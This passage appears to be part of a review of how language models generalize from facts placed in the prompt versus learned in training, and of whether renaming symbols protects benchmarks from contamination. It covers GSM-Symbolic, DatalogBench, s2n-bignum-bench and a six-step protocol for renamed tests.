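Empty symbols can also guarantee that a model has never seen a fact before. The experimenter can then put the same fact either in the prompt or in the weights, through fine-tuning, and compare what the model can do with it. Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025), in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, did this with Gemini 1.5 Flash and four main datasets:

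- 100 comparisons, such as "femp are more dangerous than glon", each in ten training examples. The test asks whether glon are more or less dangerous than femp.
- 69 pairs of statements, such as "All glon are yomp" and "All troff are glon". The test asks what follows about troff and yomp.
- 3,600 descriptions of fictional celebrities with ordinary names. For the tested celebrities, the name always comes before the description in training, and the test gives the description and asks for the name.
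- 2,200 short documents about 110 categories of animals and objects, with invented words for all the nouns, verbs and adjectives.

In the prompt condition, the model received the question along with the whole dataset, or an eighth of its documents if the dataset was one of the largest. In the other condition, the model trained on the dataset for 200 to 1,000 steps and then answered without the dataset in its prompt.

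The contrast was greatest for the celebrities. With the descriptions in the prompt, the model chose the right name nearly every time. After fine-tuning, it was almost never right, scoring well below the 25 percent expected from guessing among four names. It always chose celebrities whose names it had learned to predict in training, whatever the description.

The prompt also had a large advantage on the paired statements and a smaller one on the nonsense comparisons and the documents. Neither method worked well when the documents stated only which larger category a category belonged to and the model had to infer the rest. A smaller version of Gemini did worse with the prompt than with fine-tuning on some tests. Fine-tuning improved greatly, sometimes beyond the prompt, when a model first wrote out inferences from the dataset and the researchers added them to the training examples.

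In a side experiment, the researchers replaced the fictional celebrities' names with nonsense words, and accuracy in the prompt condition fell significantly. The celebrities were invented in both versions, so the model had no memory of either, and the drop reflects the change of names. The nonsense datasets may therefore understate the advantage of putting facts in the prompt.

The main experiments tested one model family, but other researchers have found similar gaps. *New News* (Park, 2025) tested Qwen 2.5 models on made-up but plausible news items and found one. *The Illusion of Latent Generalization* (Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry, 2026) reused the nonsense comparisons but required models to produce the missing word instead of choosing an answer. Accuracy on reversed facts was near zero after ordinary next-word training. It rose to 16.7 percent in Gemma 3 4B and 60.2 percent in BERT when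 training also hid words for the model to restore. Accuracy was zero when the training never hid the word that the reversed question asks for. The models seem to store "A is above B" and "B is below A" as separate facts.

*Latent learning* (Lampinen, Engelcke and colleagues, 2025) suggests a general reason: training stores information in a form suited to the task being trained. A model that learns to continue "Plato taught" with "Aristotle" gets no practice in answering who taught Aristotle. When the sentence is in the prompt, the model can read it in either direction.

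A model can recall facts and still fail to combine them. Dai and colleagues fine-tuned six models on biomedical and academic facts that the models mostly did not know. The models then recalled at least 97 percent of the facts but answered only 5 to 18 percent of questions that required combining two of them. Copying the model's internal state for the question's subject from one layer to another raised Qwen 2.5 7B's accuracy on the biomedical questions from 12 to 50 percent. The researchers used the correct answers to choose the best layers, so 50 percent is an upper bound for this method, but the gain shows that the model had some of the necessary information and had failed to use it.

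Written reasoning can recover part of this knowledge, because a model can recall a fact and then work with it as text. Chaudhry, Thiagarajan and Lampinen (2026), in *Improving Latent Generalization Using Test-time Compute*, trained Gemini 2.5 Flash to reason about facts it had learned in fine-tuning. On questions that combine two facts, it did about as well as a model with the whole dataset in its prompt. On pure reversals, it could only propose candidates and check each against its memory. This worked better than answering immediately, but the checks were unreliable, and it scored well below a model with the facts in its prompt.

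## Whether renaming protects capability tests from contamination

Renaming stops a model from reciting a published solution or recalling it from a familiar name. It doesn't remove the model's knowledge of methods, its ability to recognize a problem's structure, or the benefit of practice on similar problems, including renamed ones. Knowing the right algorithm is often the skill a test should measure, so testers have to decide what counts as contamination before they can tell whether renaming prevents it.

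### GSM-Symbolic and its critics

*GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024) introduced one of the best-known renamed tests, though it is now mainly of historical interest. It turned 100 test problems from GSM8K, a public set of school math word problems, into templates and filled in each one 50 times with new names and numbers. New numbers protect better against contamination than new names alone because they change the answer, so a model that repeats the old answer is wrong.

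Of the 25 models tested, 21 did better on the original problems than on a typical set of new ones. The size of the drop varied widely:

| Model | Original problems | New versions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 95.0% | 94.9% |
| o1-mini | 93.0% | 94.5% |
| o1-preview | 96.0% | 92.7% |
| Phi-3-mini | 85.0% | 80.7% |
| Gemma 2 9B, instruction-tuned | 87.0% | 79.1% |
| Phi-2 | 53.0% | 41.4% |

When only the names changed, scores stayed much closer to the original scores. The new names were ordinary, such as a different person or food, so they removed cues tied to the old names without adding strange strings. The models seem to have depended little on those cues. Mirzadeh and colleagues suggested contamination as one explanation for the overall drop, and hypothesized that the models copied reasoning steps from training data instead of reasoning logically.

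Ivanova, Ilievski and Konstantinov (2025), in *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models*, objected that the original analysis treated the score on the 100 original problems as exact. A model that can solve 85 percent of such problems will score anywhere from about 78 to 92 percent on a particular hundred, and Phi-3-mini's 4.3-point drop is well within that variation. In an appendix, Mirzadeh and colleagues accept that their results are not significant under the critics' assumptions, though they don't share those assumptions.

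They also found it striking that a model's score varied between the 50 sets of new problems, by more than 12 points for Gemma 2 9B. Chance alone can explain that much variation. If a solver had a 79 percent chance of getting each problem right, regardless of the names and numbers, its scores across sets of 100 would have a standard deviation of about 4.1 points. The standard deviation of Gemma's scores was 3.0 points.

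*The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* (Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez, 2026) retested 20 of the open models with a method that accounts for some templates being harder than others. Only eight showed a significant change. The new problems also contained larger numbers than the originals, and after adjusting for this, four of the eight changes were no longer significant. Phi-2's drop disappeared when the model wrote a program to do the arithmetic. Gemma 2 9B and Mathstral 7B were the only models for which the researchers found no explanation other than patterns learned in training.

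A drop that isn't statistically significant may still be real, since 100 original problems are too few to detect a small one. But the result for 21 out of 25 models is weaker evidence than it seems, because all the models answered the same problems, and larger numbers in the problems would shift all their scores in the same direction.

The drops in later tests were mostly small. *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* (2026) reports that the scores of three models fell by an average of 1.4 points when they wrote out their reasoning and 4.3 points when they answered directly. In *Adaptive Coopetition* (2025), DeepSeek V3, Gemma 3 27B and GPT-4o all scored about 90 percent on GSM-Symbolic and did similarly well on GSM8K. Some models with 4 to 8 billion parameters still do worse on the new versions. The 2024 results are therefore poor evidence of what current models can do.

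### Training on disguised problems

Disguising a test protects it less once models can train on the disguise. In *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant*, Al-Lawati, Lucas and colleagues (2026) write that modern models often overcome synonyms, shuffled answer options and ciphers that rename parts of programs, because they have already trained on these formats. They cite a conference paper by Samuel and two colleagues as evidence.

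In *Towards Data Contamination Detection for Modern Large Language Models*, Samuel, Zhou and Zou (2024) compared five methods of detecting contamination, but they didn't test whether renaming protects against it. In the most relevant experiment, they trained Llama 2 70B on parts of six benchmarks, keeping the questions unchanged but replacing the original answers with worked solutions. None of the five methods consistently tracked how much of each benchmark the model had seen. For example, one method scores a text by its least probable words. On a set of science questions, its score shifted by 1.78 for a portion that was half in the training data and by 1.73 for a portion the model had not trained on. Testers therefore can't count on detecting contamination afterwards.

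Other evidence supports the claim better. Symbol tuning, which trains models on arbitrary labels, raised their scores on new arbitrary labels. QwQ-32B quickly recognized Blocksworld under random strings, which suggests that its training data included a disguised version. Samuel and colleagues also describe an experiment by Yao and colleagues in which training on translated test questions inflated scores without triggering the usual contamination detectors. Lan, Cao and colleagues warn in *The Illusion of Reasoning* that developers can do the same with paraphrased questions.

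Models can now be trained on problems generated with GSM-Symbolic's own scheme. Reasoning Gym, a collection of problem generators, includes a version of it, which *Learning Stratified Policies for Inference-Time Objectives* (2026) uses as a task in research on training methods. It is unclear how much such training helps. When Mirzadeh and colleagues trained Phi-3.5 on 10,000 problems from 50 templates, its score on other templates of the same difficulty rose only slightly.

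*From Implicit to Explicit* (2026) reports much larger gains from other kinds of training. Llama 3.1 8B's score on GSM-Symbolic rose from 52.9 to 70.7 percent after training on worked solutions, and to 79.6 percent with a method that focuses on the logical relations in a problem. The paper attributes the second method's advantage to better understanding and less reliance on memorized patterns. The GSM-Symbolic scores can't confirm this explanation, because practice on similar problems could also raise them.

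### Programs and proofs that remain recognizable

Datalog is a language in which rules derive new facts from given ones. For example, two rules can turn a list of direct roads between towns into a list of all pairs of towns with a route between them. *DatalogBench* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) has 136 tasks built from public programs. In each task, a model reads a question in English and writes a program to answer it. The researchers renamed the relations ("road" is a relation in the example above) and generated new input facts. A program copied word for word from the published version would fail because it would use names the task doesn't declare.

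Renaming symbols doesn't prevent a model from remembering the algorithm. Li and colleagues consider such recall ordinary competence for a standard problem like finding routes. For an unusual program, such as a particular way of analysing pointers in code, they regard it as closer to real exposure and say they can't rule it out.

The researchers searched 10,608 programs written by models for names that occur in the public sources but not in the task. They found 1,831, but most are weak evidence of copying. The researchers had independently chosen 638 of these names for their own solutions to the same tasks, and many others were obvious choices, such as "Reach" and "Ancestor". The search would also miss a model that copied a program's structure but used the new names correctly, so the researchers treat it as a diagnostic rather than a guarantee.

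A further check compared 27 tasks whose solutions had been public only in a language other than Datalog with the other 109 tasks. Models solved 59.1 percent of the first group and 56.5 percent of the second. The 95 percent interval for the difference runs from −10.9 to 15.4 points, so public Datalog solutions could still have given models an advantage of about ten points.

Some tests can be only partly disguised. In *s2n-bignum-bench*, Rao, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked a model to prove 2,284 statements about cryptographic code used at Amazon, all of which already had proofs. To make memorized statements harder to recognize, they spelled out the type of every part of a statement, such as number or machine word. This works for only about 70 percent of the statements, because the proof software can't always read its own expanded output. The rest keep their original form.

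GPT-5.3-Codex proved 5.3 percent of the statements, or about 121, at high effort. Roughly 685 statements had no disguise, so every success could in principle have come from that group. Scoring the disguised and undisguised statements separately would show whether the model did better on the undisguised ones, but the comparison would be fair only if the two groups were equally difficult.

### Four defences compared

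A fresh random renaming is one of four common ways to protect a test:

| Defence | Protection | Cost | Reproducibility | Validity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh random names at each run | Blocks recall of old names and earlier disguises, but not of methods or structure | Low, once a program can rename and check the problems | Good, if testers publish the program and random seeds | Strange names can make problems harder |
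| Newly generated problems | Blocks recall of particular solutions until the problems spread online | Moderate | Good, if testers publish the problems afterwards | Problems may be easier, harder or less realistic than the originals |
| Private test set | Blocks recall as long as nothing leaks | High, because someone has to host and guard the test | Outsiders have to trust the host | Good, since realistic problems can keep their usual names |
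| Secret task | Also hinders practice aimed at that type of task | Moderate, but a leak ruins the whole test | Poor | Outsiders can't judge what the score measures |

The evidence for fresh names is mixed. In the TLA+ experiment by Bisharat and colleagues, renaming removed only about half of the measurable trace of memory. But using new names in every run prevents models from memorizing a single published set, as may have happened with Mystery Blocksworld, and lets testers see how much scores vary between sets.

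Newly generated problems, like those in the planning study by Corrêa and colleagues, protect against recall better than renaming does. Al-Lawati and colleagues cite a private set of new problems in the style of GSM8K, on which some models were up to 13 percent less accurate than on GSM8K itself. They also point out that new problems soon enter training data once published. A generator can keep producing more, but if it is public, developers can train models on its problems.

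A private test can stay in use longer. Al-Lawati and colleagues say its drawbacks include less frequent testing and a barrier for developers of open models. Companies are usually unwilling to hand over their models' weights, and testing a model over the internet sends the questions to its developer. The 2026 linguistics Olympiad briefly served as a private test, because Sánchez and colleagues tested models before the problems became public.

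Keeping the questions private doesn't stop developers from training on the same type of task. The research organization Epoch AI tries to prevent this in *Mystery Game Puzzles* (2026) by hiding the type as well. The test consists of 100 positions from a variant of a well-known game, and the model has to find the single best move in each. Epoch AI doesn't name the game or publish the prompt, any example positions or the models' transcripts, so outsiders can't check whether a low score comes from weak play, a confusing format or unfamiliar rules. With 100 puzzles, a score of 50 percent has a margin of error of about 10 points either way. The secrecy makes deliberate preparation harder, but a model can still use what it already knows about the well-known game.

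Al-Lawati and colleagues propose replacing published test questions with the numbers a model computes internally while reading them. Another model could answer from a translated version of these numbers, but developers couldn't use them for ordinary training. The proposal still needs a reliable way to translate between models. Researchers have also recovered the original text from such numbers for some types of model. Storage is another problem, since the numbers for 100,000 tokens can take up 50 gigabytes before compression.

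### When names carry information

Stronger protection can make a test less useful, because many tasks require understanding names. In DatalogBench, 25 tasks have a definite answer only if the reader knows terms from the field, such as what it means for an object to "escape". Models solved 37.9 percent of these and 61.3 percent of the others, though Li and colleagues caution that the programs for the 25 tasks also tend to be more complex. Replacing such terms with random strings would remove part of the question, so a low score would be weak evidence of how well a model reasons.

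A test with empty symbols is most relevant to work in which names are missing or unfamiliar, such as reading decompiled code, proving theorems in a new theory or maintaining software full of a company's private jargon. New problems with ordinary names more closely resemble everyday programming. This is a judgement about resemblance, since neither DatalogBench nor s2n-bignum-bench measures how well its scores predict success at work. Renaming may also matter less for choosing between models than for estimating what a single model can do. In the planning study by Corrêa and colleagues, the six models ranked in the same order with standard names and with random strings.

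### A protocol for renamed tests

A tester who still wants to use renaming can guard against the main errors in six steps:

1. **Check by machine that the problems are equivalent.** A faulty renaming can make a problem harder or unsolvable, like a careless respelling of Turkish vowels. Li and colleagues ran every reference program again after renaming and kept a task only if the outputs matched exactly. A person still has to check the English text, and items that the disguise doesn't cover need a separate score.

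2. **Grade what an answer does, not what it calls things.** Otherwise a model can fail because it didn't guess a hidden name, as happened in the TLA+ experiment. The grader needs testing too. Li and colleagues made 1,521 faulty versions of their reference programs, and their test inputs exposed 94.7 percent of them. Inputs that the model hasn't seen are essential. Of about 130 programs per run that were right on the sample input, those inputs rejected 15 to 17.

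3. **Add a version with new but meaningful names.** This prevents a tester from mistaking the loss of helpful words for the loss of a memory. Let O be the score with the original names, M the score with different names that are equally informative, and E the score with empty symbols. Then

   O − E = (O − M) + (M − E).

The first difference reflects reliance on the particular old names, and the second reflects the loss of meaning and the difficulty of unfamiliar strings. How well this separates the effects depends on how well the new names fit, and they may fit less well than the old ones.

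4. **Measure the cost of new names separately.** People who can solve the originals, or models with known training data, provide a baseline. Without one, a tester may attribute the whole drop to memorization.

5. **Read the model's reasoning for signs of recognition.** A small drop may mean that the model identified the original problem and translated the names back. Finding no such signs doesn't prove that the problem was new to the model, since Lan and colleagues report that written reasoning can mask memorization.

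6. **Report both scores, with their margins of error.** *A2RBench* (2026) does the first of these for 14 models on 1,054 tasks, giving accuracy with the original and the replaced symbols. It also treats the difference as a proxy for an "illusion of understanding", which would need the controls in steps 3 and 4. A difference alone can be badly misleading. In the planning study, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 3.1 Pro lost similar numbers of tasks after renaming, but GPT-4.1 had none left.
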